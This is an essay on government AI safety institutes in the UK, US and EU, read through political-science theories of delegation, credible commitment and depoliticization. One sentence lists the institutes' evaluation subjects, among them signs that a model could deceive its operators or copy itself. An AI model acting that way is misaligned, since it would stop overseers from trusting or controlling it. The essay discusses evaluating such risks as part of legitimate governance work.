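# AI safety institutes, independent agencies and the depoliticization of decisions about AI risk

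## What are the AI safety institutes, and what does depoliticization mean?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence models and advise on their dangers. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own in the same week, and the European Commission followed early in 2024 with an AI Office that also has a law to enforce. The people who run these bodies are unelected, but their work bears on questions on which citizens disagree, such as how dangerous a model may be before somebody should stop it. Political scientists have long studied what happens when elected governments hand such questions to unelected experts, and one of their names for this transfer is depoliticization.

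### Frontier models and how governments test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft a letter, whereas older AI programs did one job each. The category changes as the technology improves, and people disagree about which models belong in it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) acknowledged that the term was contested in its institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and adopted a working definition that roughly means the cutting edge of the field. The paper also allowed the institute to work on narrow systems, built for one task, where the potential for harm is high.

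A company can give outside testers access to a model after training it and before releasing it. The testers then run evaluations, which DSIT defined as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties. The simplest kind is a large set of questions with automatic scoring. In another, specialists in a field such as virology or computer intrusion try to get help that the model should refuse to give. Testers may also give the model software tools and a long task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. A slower method measures uplift, the difference between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it. The methods are still unsettled, and draft guidance on evaluating uplift from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

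DSIT named four subjects for its institute's early evaluations. The first was dual-use capability, meaning skills useful to both criminals and honest users, in areas such as cybercrime, chemistry and biology. The second was harm to society, including bias, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. The third was the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their models. The fourth was signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. DSIT acknowledged that evaluations might not find the full extent of a model's abilities and might not be able to assure anyone that its safeguards work. A clean result therefore means that the testers found no danger with the methods, access and time they had.

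### The institutes in London, Washington and Brussels

The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a task force that ministers announced in April 2023. The task force was called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The Prime Minister announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to Donelan (2023), *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute opened on 2 November, at the close of an international summit on AI safety. A UK government press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, presented it as a permanent version of the task force. Its parent department, DSIT, gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its main task is evaluating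 models, but it also does safety research and helps companies, governments and the public exchange information. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and still describes itself as a research organisation within DSIT.

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) also dates from November 2023 and is part of NIST, the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. In autumn 2026 its name changed again, and NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact within the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of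 abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, and it needs no company's permission to assess those that are open-weight, because anyone can download their files. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, in 2026.

The EU AI Office was set up differently, by the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February of that year. The Commission, the EU's executive, made the Office part of one of its own departments, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology. The Office's main task is to implement and enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which was then awaiting formal adoption. To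 do this, the Office develops tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, investigates possible breaches of the rules and helps to prepare the Commission's decisions. It also promotes the industry it regulates, because the Commission asked it to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe.

Nine countries and the European Union have linked their bodies in an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

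### Delegation, and politics at one remove

Much of the vocabulary for arrangements like these comes from Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*. They define a non-majoritarian institution as a governmental body that has its own specialised public authority but is neither directly elected nor directly managed by elected officials. Examples include central banks, specialised courts, independent regulators and the European Commission. They define delegation as a decision in public law that transfers policy-making authority from elected politicians, or from bodies they manage, to such an institution. The politicians who delegate are the principal, and the institution is the agent.

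British officials use a looser term, arm's-length body, for a public body that ministers set up and fund but do not direct day to day. The term covers many bodies that have little to do with governing, such as some national museums.

Most later writers start from Peter Burnham's 2001 definition of depoliticization as a form of statecraft that places "at one remove the political character of decision-making". Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, quotes this definition and calls it foundational. Statecraft here means the craft of governing and staying in office. "At one remove" means that the choice stays political, but ministers stand further from it, and the anger over an unpopular result falls on somebody else. As Wamsley explains the idea, authority moves to places that the public sees less and can less easily hold to account.

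Depoliticization can therefore be real, when a minister gives up a decision, or only apparent, when an expert body announces a decision that the minister still steers. Repoliticization is the reverse, in which a decision returns to open dispute or to a politician's direct control.

Wamsley names central bank independence as the most emblematic reform of this type, and a recent Bank of England decision illustrates its effect. On 5 November 2026 the Bank raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 4%, the first rise since 2023. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee voted eight to one in favour, as Popowicz reported in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* (2026); at the previous vote only three members had wanted an increase. Savers could expect to gain, but many people with mortgages would pay more, as Grice discusses in *Mortgage holders brace for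 ‘painful rise’ after interest rate hike* (2026).

Thirty years earlier, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, would have made this decision and had to defend it in the House of Commons. The *Bank of England Act 1998* ended the Treasury's general power to direct the Bank on monetary policy and gave the Bank the objective of price stability. Ministers can still take the decision back under the reserve powers in the Act's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), but only in the public interest and in "extreme economic circumstances", and the order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days. A borrower who resents the rise of November 2026 cannot vote the committee out, and the Chancellor can truthfully tell anyone who complains that the Bank made the decision.

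Politicians still kept some control. The Treasury defines price stability, currently as 2% inflation. The Chancellor appoints four members of the committee, and a Treasury observer may attend and speak but not vote, according to the Bank of England's account of the Act. Thatcher and Stone Sweet define an agent's "zone of discretion" as the sum of the powers that the principal has delegated minus the sum of the controls that the principal has kept. The Bank's zone is wide but has clear limits, since it sets the interest rate to meet a target chosen by the Treasury.

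Moving the decision did not make its effects neutral, since an interest rate rise takes from some households and gives to others no matter who votes for it. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022) likewise argue in *Reversing delegation?* that the decisions of non-majoritarian institutions in general involve policy choices and create winners and losers, so they are not merely technical.

### Measuring, judging and deciding

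How well the comparison with central banks fits the AI institutes depends on what governments have delegated to them, and public debate often confuses three activities. One is measurement. For example, testers might find that novices complete 30% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure with a new model's help and 20% without it (these figures are invented).

It takes judgment to decide whether a gain of ten percentage points is acceptable in a model that also helps medical students and drug researchers. More testing may make the figures more precise, but it cannot settle that question. Two people who accept both figures can still disagree about how much danger the benefits justify, or about who should bear that danger.

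Deciding whether to release, delay, restrict or shelve the model is another separate step. A company might judge the risk to be high and release the model anyway because a competitor is about to release something similar.

On paper, DSIT limited its institute to measurement. The founding paper described a body that is not a regulator, does not determine government regulation and is not responsible for release decisions, which stayed with the companies. Its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests, and it would not designate any system as "safe". DSIT hoped that the results would lead to better-informed decisions by "governments and companies", which leaves open which of the two should judge what risk is acceptable.

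Politicians do not always distinguish between these activities when they talk about the institutes. In May 2025, a week before the US institute was renamed, Lutnick described it as a place to go with questions. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes two of them: "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" Lutnick then added that the government was not going to regulate it. Testers can answer the first question from their records, but answering the second requires a judgment about acceptable risk, which DSIT had said its own institute would not make.

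The UK AISI received little power compared with the Bank of England. The Bank's committee forecasts inflation, weighs the harm of acting against the harm of waiting, and sets the rate. The AISI only does something like the first of these tasks. It is doubtful that the AISI counts as a non-majoritarian institution, because Thatcher and Stone Sweet exclude any body that is merely a department or office of a larger bureaucracy. The same doubt applies to the US body inside NIST. The EU AI Office is an odd case because it is an office within a larger organisation that is itself non-majoritarian.

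The worry about depoliticization remains, because a body can have political influence without the power to make decisions. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility does not set taxes or cut spending, but it produces the official forecasts of the public finances. Wamsley treats it as a paradigm of the technocratic agency because those forecasts shape the conditions in which ministers make their budgets. The AI institutes probably resemble it more than they resemble the Bank. One difference is that British governments have bound themselves to fiscal rules, so an unfavourable forecast can force a chancellor to act, while DSIT attached no consequence to an unfavourable evaluation.

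Donelan's foreword to the founding paper shows why the worry arises. She acknowledged that the existence of some AI risks is "contentious and polarising", and promised that the institute would move discussion "from the speculative and philosophical, further towards the scientific and empirical". A critic can read that promise as open depoliticization that turns a dispute about values into a research programme in which most citizens have no say. A defender can reply that it makes sense to establish the facts first and leave the choice with ministers, who can redirect the institute or close it.

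Do these bodies move contested choices beyond the reach of voters, or do politicians still make them? The answer may differ between measuring, judging and deciding, and between the UK, the US and the EU, and it may be neither. When the UK AISI opened, the company that had built a frontier model decided whether to release it, so ministers had no such decision to delegate. But a government can still keep the question of who should decide out of Parliament by setting up a technical body where it might have passed a law.

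## Why do elected governments hand decisions to independent bodies?

Scholars of the US Congress have long tried to explain why governments set up technical bodies instead of passing laws. Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, asked when and why Congress creates a regulatory agency instead of writing a law for the courts to enforce. He offered several possible answers and thought most of them were compatible.

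Much of the later work uses the principal-agent framework, which political scientists took from the economics of organisations. Here the politicians are the principal and the independent body is their agent. The agent usually knows more about the work than the politicians do, which is a good reason to delegate to it but also makes it hard to supervise. It may also develop its own view of good policy. Thatcher and Stone Sweet use the term "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent brings about. Politicians can narrow this gap beforehand by granting limited powers, or afterwards by monitoring the agent and reversing its decisions, but each control takes away some of the freedom that made the agent useful.

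How much control politicians keep should therefore depend on why they delegated. A minister who wants expert help can still control the experts closely. But if the aim is to make investors or foreign governments believe a promise, the minister has to give up control, because nobody will rely on a promise that the minister can cancel at will.

### Expertise and blame

The oldest explanation, that politicians lack the knowledge to design policy in detail, is incomplete according to Majone (1998) in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*. Politicians write very detailed tax laws, and ministries and parliamentary committees hire consultants or keep their own analysts. The need for expertise explains why a government employs experts, but not why it makes them independent. Delegation also saves legislators time, because the more specific a bill becomes, the clearer it is who will bear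 its costs and the harder it is to agree on.

Politicians also delegate to avoid blame. Fiorina argued, in a passage that Majone quotes, that legislators who delegate broadly "avoid or at best disguise their responsibility for the consequences". The British political scientist Christopher Hood calls this an agency strategy, in which politicians arrange for somebody else to be responsible when things go wrong. The Chancellor, for example, can tell an angry borrower that the Bank of England raised the interest rate, and benefits from this even if nobody designed the arrangement to deflect blame. Fiorina also argued that cautious legislators should prefer to delegate narrowly, because they cannot be sure what an agency will do with broad powers. Whether voters accept the transfer of blame is an empirical question.

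Majone's main objection to these explanations is that they don't account for the timing. Politicians have presumably always wanted to save time and avoid blame, yet European governments seldom delegated to independent bodies before the late twentieth century. He thinks they began to do so more often mainly because they increasingly needed to make credible commitments, which are promises that others believe because the government has given up the power to break them easily.

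### The commitment problem

The economic theory of this problem owes most to Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They assumed a government that wants what its citizens want and knows what its policies will do. Even such a government can do worse than it needs to if it chooses the best policy afresh each time.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will not pay for flood defences. Once houses have been built, though, dams and levees are worth their cost, and the government will build them. People can foresee this, so they build the houses.

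Their main example is inflation. Employers and workers often agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, real wages fall, firms hire more people and output goes up. A government that considers output too low therefore has a reason to create some surprise inflation. One can write its aim as a loss to be kept as small as possible:

L = π² + λ(a(π − πᵉ) − k)²

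Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number a is the extra output from each point of surprise inflation, k is the output gain the government wants, and λ is the weight it gives to output relative to inflation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the scientific background to their Nobel prize, uses a similar formula with unemployment in place of output and credits the quadratic form to the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon.

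People form their expectations before the government chooses π, so the government treats πᵉ as fixed. The loss is smallest where π = λa(k − a(π − πᵉ)), the point at which the harm from a little more inflation equals the benefit of the extra output. But people understand the government's incentives, so with no other disturbances they forecast inflation correctly. Then πᵉ equals π, and inflation settles at λak.

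With λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, the government does best to create 1.33% inflation if people expect none. If people anticipate this and expect 1.33%, its best choice rises to 1.78%, and if they expect 1.78%, it rises to 1.93%. Inflation settles at 2%, where the government no longer gains from a further surprise. Output has not risen, and the loss is 2² + 0.5 × 4² = 12. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have the same output and a loss of 8.

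| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government breaks a promise that people believed | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| The government keeps a binding promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| The government cannot bind itself | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

Barro and Gordon (1983) rank the three outcomes in the same order in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, using a slightly different loss formula. A government can reach the best outcome only by fooling people, which it cannot do systematically.

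They also asked whether concern for its reputation could make a government keep its promise on inflation without a binding rule. In their example, people who catch the government cheating expect high inflation in the next period and then trust it again. With the numbers above, cheating reduces the government's loss by 2.67 now and raises it by 4 in the next period, so a government will cheat if it counts next period's losses at less than two-thirds of today's. In Barro and Gordon's own formula, the gain from breaking a zero-inflation promise equals the later loss, so a government that discounts the future at all will break it, although a promise of low but positive inflation can survive. A government that may lose the next election has good reason to discount the future heavily.

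Majone finds the same difficulty in the regulation of public utilities. A power company sinks money into a network it cannot move or resell, and politicians are then tempted to hold its prices below cost. A company that foresees this will invest too little. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so to stop city governments from imposing rules that would scare off investors.

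### A stricter central banker

A promise of zero inflation whatever happens would be too rigid, since a government may need to respond to a shock such as a jump in the price of oil. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. This banker has a smaller λ in the formula above. If the banker's λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, inflation is 0.4% instead of 2%. Society's loss, still measured with its own λ of 0.5, falls from 12 to 8.16.

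This remedy also weakens the response to shocks. If an unforeseen shock would otherwise lower output by 3, a government with a λ of 0.5 would accept one extra point of inflation to limit the fall to 2. The stricter banker would accept only 0.27 points, and output would fall by 2.73. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* describes what may be a better solution, a bank that shares society's view of the trade-off between inflation and unemployment but has an inflation target below the rate society wants. In the paper's example, a bank with a target of minus 2% would produce zero inflation and still respond to shocks as society would wish. The result holds where a change in unemployment does not carry over from one period to the next, and it requires a target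 that everybody can understand and check.

Scholars disagree about how well the theory explains what governments did. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites studies supporting the claim that independent central banks lower inflation without raising average unemployment, and it traces the reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom partly to this literature. Thatcher and Stone Sweet summarise a sceptical study by the political scientist McNamara, who points out that such banks do not always bring lower inflation and that Western European governments made theirs independent in the 1990s, when inflation was already very low. On this account, politicians adopted an institution that fitted the economic ideas of the time. Both accounts may be partly right, because the model gives a good reason to delegate but politicians may have delegated for other reasons.

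### Agents, trustees and successors

Credible commitment calls for a trustee rather than an ordinary agent. In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, Majone (2001) distinguishes an ordinary agent, who follows the principal's instructions, from a trustee, who holds the power in its own right and is protected from those instructions. A trustee may even have power over the people who appointed it, as a constitutional court does. Majone argues that this fiduciary principle should be central to how nonmajoritarian institutions work.

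The distinction is one of degree. Majone describes Germany's Bundesbank as highly independent, but its independence rested on a 1957 law that a parliamentary majority could change. In 1990 Chancellor Helmut Kohl imposed immediate monetary union with East Germany over the objections of the bank's president, and the bank responded with high interest rates. The European Central Bank is closer to a pure trustee because, with minor exceptions, politicians can change its status only by amending a treaty, which requires the agreement of every member state.

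Majone's argument implies that politicians should impose fewer constraints when they delegate for credibility than when they delegate for expertise or efficiency. Franchino (2002) tested this on 601 provisions of EU law that gave powers to the European Commission. Contrary to this prediction, legal constraints in general were more often attached to delegation for credibility, which suggests that lawmakers are less willing to give up control than the argument requires.

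Politicians may also delegate decisions to constrain their successors. Majone notes that a majority in one parliament cannot bind the next, so a new majority can reverse any policy after an election. A government that expects to lose power can protect its policy by assigning it to a body that its opponents will find hard to control. This fear of successors is central to the American political scientist Terry Moe's explanation of why procedures constrain US agencies so heavily.

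A government can create the same institution to bind itself or to bind its successors, but the two aims have different implications for democracy. In the inflation model, the government gives up a power because its citizens will be better off if it doesn't hold that power. A government that locks in a contested policy takes a choice away from voters who may later want something else. Outsiders often can't easily tell which of these a government is doing, and it may be doing both.

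### Efficiency and redistribution

Majone's answer to the democratic worry is to let independent bodies pursue only efficiency, which means improving the total result so that, at least in principle, everyone could gain. He argues that elected politicians should decide on redistribution, which takes from one group to give to another, because no expert can show that one group deserves the money more.

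Low inflation is supposed to fit the rule because, in the model, everyone is better off at 8 than at 12. But the model treats citizens as identical, while an actual rise in interest rates helps savers and hurts borrowers. To meet this objection, the rule has to be weakened to allow agencies tasks that redistribute as a side effect but not as their purpose, with politicians able to step in when the side effects become large.

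Majone argues that when an agency's decision has serious effects outside its own field, for instance when an environmental rule destroys jobs, only elected policy-makers should resolve the conflict of values. They should do so openly, through a known procedure that is neither too easy nor too hard to use. His model is German merger control. If the Federal Cartel Office forbids a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it, but the minister must first get the opinion of another independent body, the Monopoly Commission. Ministers have rarely overruled the Office, and they do so publicly.

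### Which motives fit the AI institutes?

Of the reasons for delegating, the need for expertise best fits the British and American institutes. Few ministers could design a test of whether a model helps a novice to make a pathogen. The institutes' form also fits, because Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect politicians who delegate for technical knowledge to keep extensive controls, and the UK AISI and its American counterpart are both parts of larger departments that can redirect them. Majone's doubt about this explanation, that governments can get expertise without granting independence, does not apply here because that is roughly what the British and American governments did.

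For AI, the principal-agent framework also needs to include the developer. In the usual account, the agent knows more than the politicians who delegate to it. An AI developer may know more than both the politicians and the institute, and the institute depends on the developer for access. A minister who supervised the institute perfectly could still learn little about a model that the company chose not to share.

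The desire to bind successors is a poor explanation for the AI safety institutes. The UK government presented its institute as permanent, but the UK and US governments both renamed theirs within two years of opening them. A minister who wanted to bind later ministers would have established the institute by statute, with its own powers and protected appointments.

It is harder to judge whether the UK AISI helps ministers avoid blame. Companies decide on releases, so the institute cannot take the blame for them as the Bank of England does for mortgage bills, though it could take some blame for failing to give a warning. Ministers can also answer demands for legislation by pointing out that experts at the institute are already testing the models. That would be the choice between an agency and a law that interested Fiorina, although nothing in DSIT's founding paper proves that ministers had it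 in mind.

Imitation may also be part of the explanation. Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe how governments copied each other's competition authorities and telecoms regulators. They accept that these bodies nearly always met some practical need, but argue that need alone does not explain why they spread. Imitation probably helped spread the AI institutes too, since Britain and the United States launched theirs almost simultaneously and an international network followed. Copied or symbolic bodies can still become important. British governments set up their first competition authorities largely to reassure business and expected them to matter little, but the authorities gained considerable power.

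### Would a government keep a promise to hold back a model?

Credible commitment is the strongest argument for an AI body with real independence. A government might promise to block any dangerous model that lacks good safeguards. The flood plain example fits this case better than the inflation example, because the developer acts first and the government then has to deal with the result.

An example with invented figures shows how a government's promise to block models without safeguards could fail. Without safeguards, a new model would bring society benefits of 5 and expected harm of 4. Safeguards cost 2 and reduce the harm to 1. The developer earns 4 from releasing the model, before paying for any safeguards, and nothing if it isn't released. Once the developer has built the model without safeguards, society gains 1 if it is released and 0 if it is blocked, so a well-meaning government allows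 the release. The developer foresees this, skips the safeguards and earns 4 instead of 2. If the government had been able to commit to blocking the model, the developer would have paid for the safeguards and society would have gained 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 instead of 1.

The government is tempted to break its promise only for some models. If the expected harm without safeguards were 6, a release would leave society worse off by 1, and the government would block the model even if it had promised nothing. Commitment matters for models that are dangerous enough that society would have wanted safeguards, but useful enough that it would rather have the model without them than not have it. People who disagree about whether the harm is 4 or 6 will therefore also disagree about whether there is a commitment problem.

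Two features of the inflation model do not carry over to AI. In the inflation model, keeping a promise of zero inflation sacrifices no output compared with the 2% inflation that people would otherwise expect. But a blocked AI model could have helped doctors or programmers, and they lose that help even if everybody expected the government to block it. Rogoff's remedy has a larger drawback for the same reason. An AI regulator much more cautious than the public would prevent some harm, but it would also hold back useful models, and the public would lose their benefits all the time, not only after a shock.

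The other difference is competition. If a foreign company is about to release a similar model, blocking the domestic one prevents little harm and gives up most of the benefit. An independent national agency cannot solve this, since it has no authority over the foreign company. Majone describes a comparable problem with cross-border pollution, where each country's regulator is tempted to be lenient with domestic firms and other countries cannot easily detect it. He proposes giving the power to a body above the national governments. The EU AI Office is the AI body closest to this, but it sits inside the Commission. Majone (2000) warned that the Commission's growing politicisation threatened credible commitment, and recommended independent European agencies.

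Under the arrangement that DSIT described in 2023, the company decided whether to release a model, so a British minister had no general promise to break. A company that promises not to release a dangerous model may still be tempted to do so once it has paid for the training. Government testing could help by exposing a broken promise, so that the company's reputation suffers in the way that Barro and Gordon described, but only if outsiders can see the results. Unlike the inflation rate, which anyone can look up, the result of a confidential test may be known only to the company and the institute.

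### Is there a target, and who gains from a release?

The Bank of England's main goal is a single inflation target, which the public can compare with actual inflation every month. Majone considers a strict commitment to specific objectives necessary for what he calls accountability by results, and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, makes a clear goal one of his conditions for delegation. The AI institutes have no comparable target. DSIT gave its institute subjects ranging from cybercrime to bias, which can't all be measured in a common unit. Success is also hard to observe, because if no disaster follows a release, the testers may have done well or the danger may never have existed.

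Ministers could set narrower targets. For example, they could ban the release of any model that raises a novice's success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by more than a stated amount, and leave the measurement to the institute. This would copy the division of labour between the Treasury and the Bank of England. However, the target would cover only the dangers that someone had thought to list, and developers would have a reason to do well on the chosen test without making the model safer in other ways. The inflation rate is also an imperfect measure, but it is much closer to what people care about.

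Under Majone's rule, independent bodies may decide questions of efficiency, but elected politicians should decide questions of redistribution. Preventing an engineered pandemic would benefit nearly everyone, so blocking a model that would probably cause one looks like a question of efficiency, which an independent body could reasonably decide. Most decisions are less clear. An early release benefits the company and its customers, but it may contribute to a cyberattack on a hospital that has never used the model. Stricter safeguards protect the hospital but may also lead the model to refuse a legitimate request from a security researcher. Bias concerns how a system treats one group compared with another, so it is inherently distributional. An institute may measure all of these effects under Majone's rule, but elected politicians should decide how much risk to one person is acceptable for another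 person's benefit.

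## Does handing a decision to an agency take it out of politics?

Majone's division of labour works only if politicians keep making the value judgements after they hand over the technical work. Critics of delegation doubt that they do. They argue that ministers can pass off value judgements as technical or blame the agency for them, and that voters lose track of who chose what. Most of the evidence comes from central banks, regulators and local services, which have existed long enough for researchers to study the effects of delegation.

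### Governing at one remove

Burnham developed his definition of depoliticization while studying how British governments ran the economy in the 1990s. Bringing inflation down usually means high interest rates and lost jobs, and a government that visibly chooses them may lose votes at the next election. It can instead bind itself to an outside constraint and tell voters it has no choice. As Wamsley summarises the argument, governments have done this by delegating to "independent" authorities, by replacing case-by-case judgement with rules, and by joining international regimes such as the gold standard.

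One of Burnham's cases is the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept its members' exchange rates within agreed bands. Britain joined in October 1990, and ministers could then explain high interest rates in a recession as a requirement of membership. On 16 September 1992 they raised the rate from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%, but they failed to keep the pound within its band and left the mechanism. The Conservatives' reputation for managing the economy well collapsed, so the outside constraint did not protect them for long.

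Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, thinks that politics persists in such arrangements, and that ministers who distance themselves from a contested decision may "paradoxically enhance political control". For example, a Chancellor who sets the inflation target but leaves interest rates to the central bank still gets a low-inflation policy, and hears from fewer mortgage holders, exporters and anxious MPs before each rate decision.

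The Bank of England's independence fits both this account and the theory of credible commitment, but they imply different behaviour by ministers afterwards. Ministers who wanted credibility would stay out even when the Bank's decisions hurt them, while those who wanted to escape blame would keep quietly influencing its decisions and mention its independence mainly when the news was bad.

Wamsley finds an unresolved tension in Burnham's work. Part of the work describes particular politicians shifting blame for electoral reasons, and a historian could look for those reasons in cabinet papers. The other part draws on Open Marxism, a school of thought which holds that every capitalist state must keep politics separate from economics. It is hard to imagine evidence against that claim. Wamsley also objects that the claim cannot explain why politicians in some periods bring economic questions back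 into open dispute.

### Agencies, rules and persuasion

In *Depoliticisation*, Flinders and Buller (2006) divided the methods of depoliticization into institutional, rule-based and preference-shaping tactics. They also suggested calling depoliticization "arena-shifting", because the politics continues elsewhere.

In the institutional tactic, a government delegates a decision to an appointed body. In the rule-based tactic, it adopts a formula that is supposed to decide for it, such as Gordon Brown's "golden rule" that the British government would borrow only to invest over the economic cycle. Preference-shaping only requires politicians to persuade people that a matter is beyond anyone's control, as the centre-left governments of the 1990s did when they described globalisation as a force to which every country had to adapt.

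Rules constrain politicians less than they seem to. Wamsley notes that British politicians have often broken or adjusted their fiscal rules, and that several scholars think the appeal to discipline matters more than the rule itself. A finance minister can cite the rule when refusing money to a colleague and rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. The decision is depoliticized mostly in appearance, because the same minister still makes it.

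A government could use any of these tactics on frontier AI. It might leave testing to an institute, adopt a numerical limit on dangerous capabilities, or tell Parliament that a race with foreign developers leaves it no choice. Only the first involves an AI safety institute, so someone who studied only the institutes could miss the most effective way of ending the debate.

### From government to fate

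The British political scientist Colin Hay defines politics broadly as "the realm of contingency and deliberation", a phrase quoted in *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*. By this definition, a matter is political if people could arrange it differently and can argue about how, so a great deal of politics happens outside government.

Hay places issues on a scale with four levels. At the top are matters that government decides. Next are matters that people debate in public but government does not decide, then matters that individuals deal with privately, and at the bottom matters that everyone regards as fate. Depoliticization is a move down this scale. British ministers moved an issue from the first level to the second when they privatised state assets in the 1980s. A government that leaves environmental damage to the conscience of shoppers moves it to the third level. An issue reaches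 the bottom when people stop believing that anyone could change the outcome.

Issues can also become more political. Social movements persuaded people that troubles they had thought were private were shared and could be changed, and legislators have taken up the issue of smacking children, which parents once regarded as their own business.

On Hay's scale, the founding of the UK AISI looks like politicization. Developers had been testing their own models and deciding privately what to do about the results. The institute moved some of that work up the scale by bringing it into a government department. A critic can call this depoliticization only by comparing it with an alternative, such as a law that Parliament might otherwise have debated. That comparison is reasonable, but it relies on a hypothetical debate that nobody can observe.

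*Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* makes a different criticism, that Hay's scale describes where issues move but doesn't explain why. Hay does discuss the influence of free-market economics, but mainly as a set of beliefs held by voters, journalists and politicians. The chapter examines where those beliefs came from and whose power they serve. This criticism matters much more for explaining why depoliticization happened than for recognising it.

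*Rethinking Depoliticisation* (Wood 2014) summarises an article Wood co-wrote with Matthew Flinders, which turned Hay's steps into three forms of depoliticisation. In the governmental form, ministers delegate a decision. In the societal form, the press, politicians and other public figures stop talking about an issue. In the discursive form, people may talk about an issue constantly, but as though there were no choice to make. Wood's example is a debate on immigration in which people discuss only how to reduce it.

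These forms need not occur together. Wood points out that governments often hand morally charged policies, such as fertility treatment, to arm's-length bodies while the public argues loudly about the issues. So a count of news stories would be poor evidence of whether AI has become a political issue, since a thousand articles describing its advance as unstoppable might make readers feel that there was nothing to decide.

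### Faith in laws and guardians

Roberts (2011), in *The Logic of Discipline*, applies a similar criticism to the reforms of 1978 to 2008, when governments around the world reorganized their central banks, budget controls, tax collection, regulators, ports and airports. He attributes these changes to a shared belief that democratic politics could not be trusted to produce sensible policy and that governments should give more power to what he calls "technocrat-guardians".

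Roberts reports that opponents of this programme pointed to the damage the guardians did to democratic values. He also reports that many of the reforms failed because its supporters had underestimated how complicated it is to change a government. If new statutes often failed to change how officials behaved, the guardians were probably less powerful and less protected than their opponents feared. One therefore can't tell from a law alone how far a government has depoliticized a decision.

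### What the critics may be missing

Politicians can take decisions back, and sometimes win votes by promising to. Wamsley describes how parties of the populist left and nationalist right gained support by reopening questions that earlier governments had left to experts. Berlin took its water company back from private investors, and Ross Beveridge and Matthias Naumann used the case to study strategies of repoliticization.

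Latin American central banks offer evidence on when politicians are likely to take back a delegated decision. Bodea and Garriga (2022), in *Central bank independence in Latin America*, observe that independent banks in the region kept prices stable but limited what governments could do. They argue that how hard politicians push back depends on how far the government's preferences have moved from the bank's and how many procedural hurdles stand in the way of changing the law. If this is right, a delegated decision may look settled for years only because the agency has been doing roughly what ministers wanted.

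Hay replies in *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice* that the early theory can already account for such reversals. That seems fair, since issues can move in both directions on his scale. But a theory that allows both explains little unless it also predicts when to expect each. The democratic worry also remains despite the possibility of reversal, because an agency can make many decisions before a government takes back its powers.

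A stronger reply is that delegation sometimes exposes a decision to more scrutiny. The Bank of England publishes its committee's votes, so outsiders can see when members disagree, whereas a Chancellor deciding alone has no vote to publish. Dan reviewed research on government agencies in Europe and found improvements in transparency and accountability in various countries, although the evidence for them was less clear than the evidence for better working processes. Of the studies reviewed, 46% raised concerns about fragmentation, coordination or the stability of organisations.

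Delegating a decision can also insulate it from political pressure without keeping it out of public debate. In 2005 and 2006 Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises on the treatments that the health service should pay for, had to appraise the breast cancer drug Herceptin during a national controversy. Formal procedures and a habit of deferring to scientific expertise protected the agency from the pressure, making it harder for campaigners to change the result.

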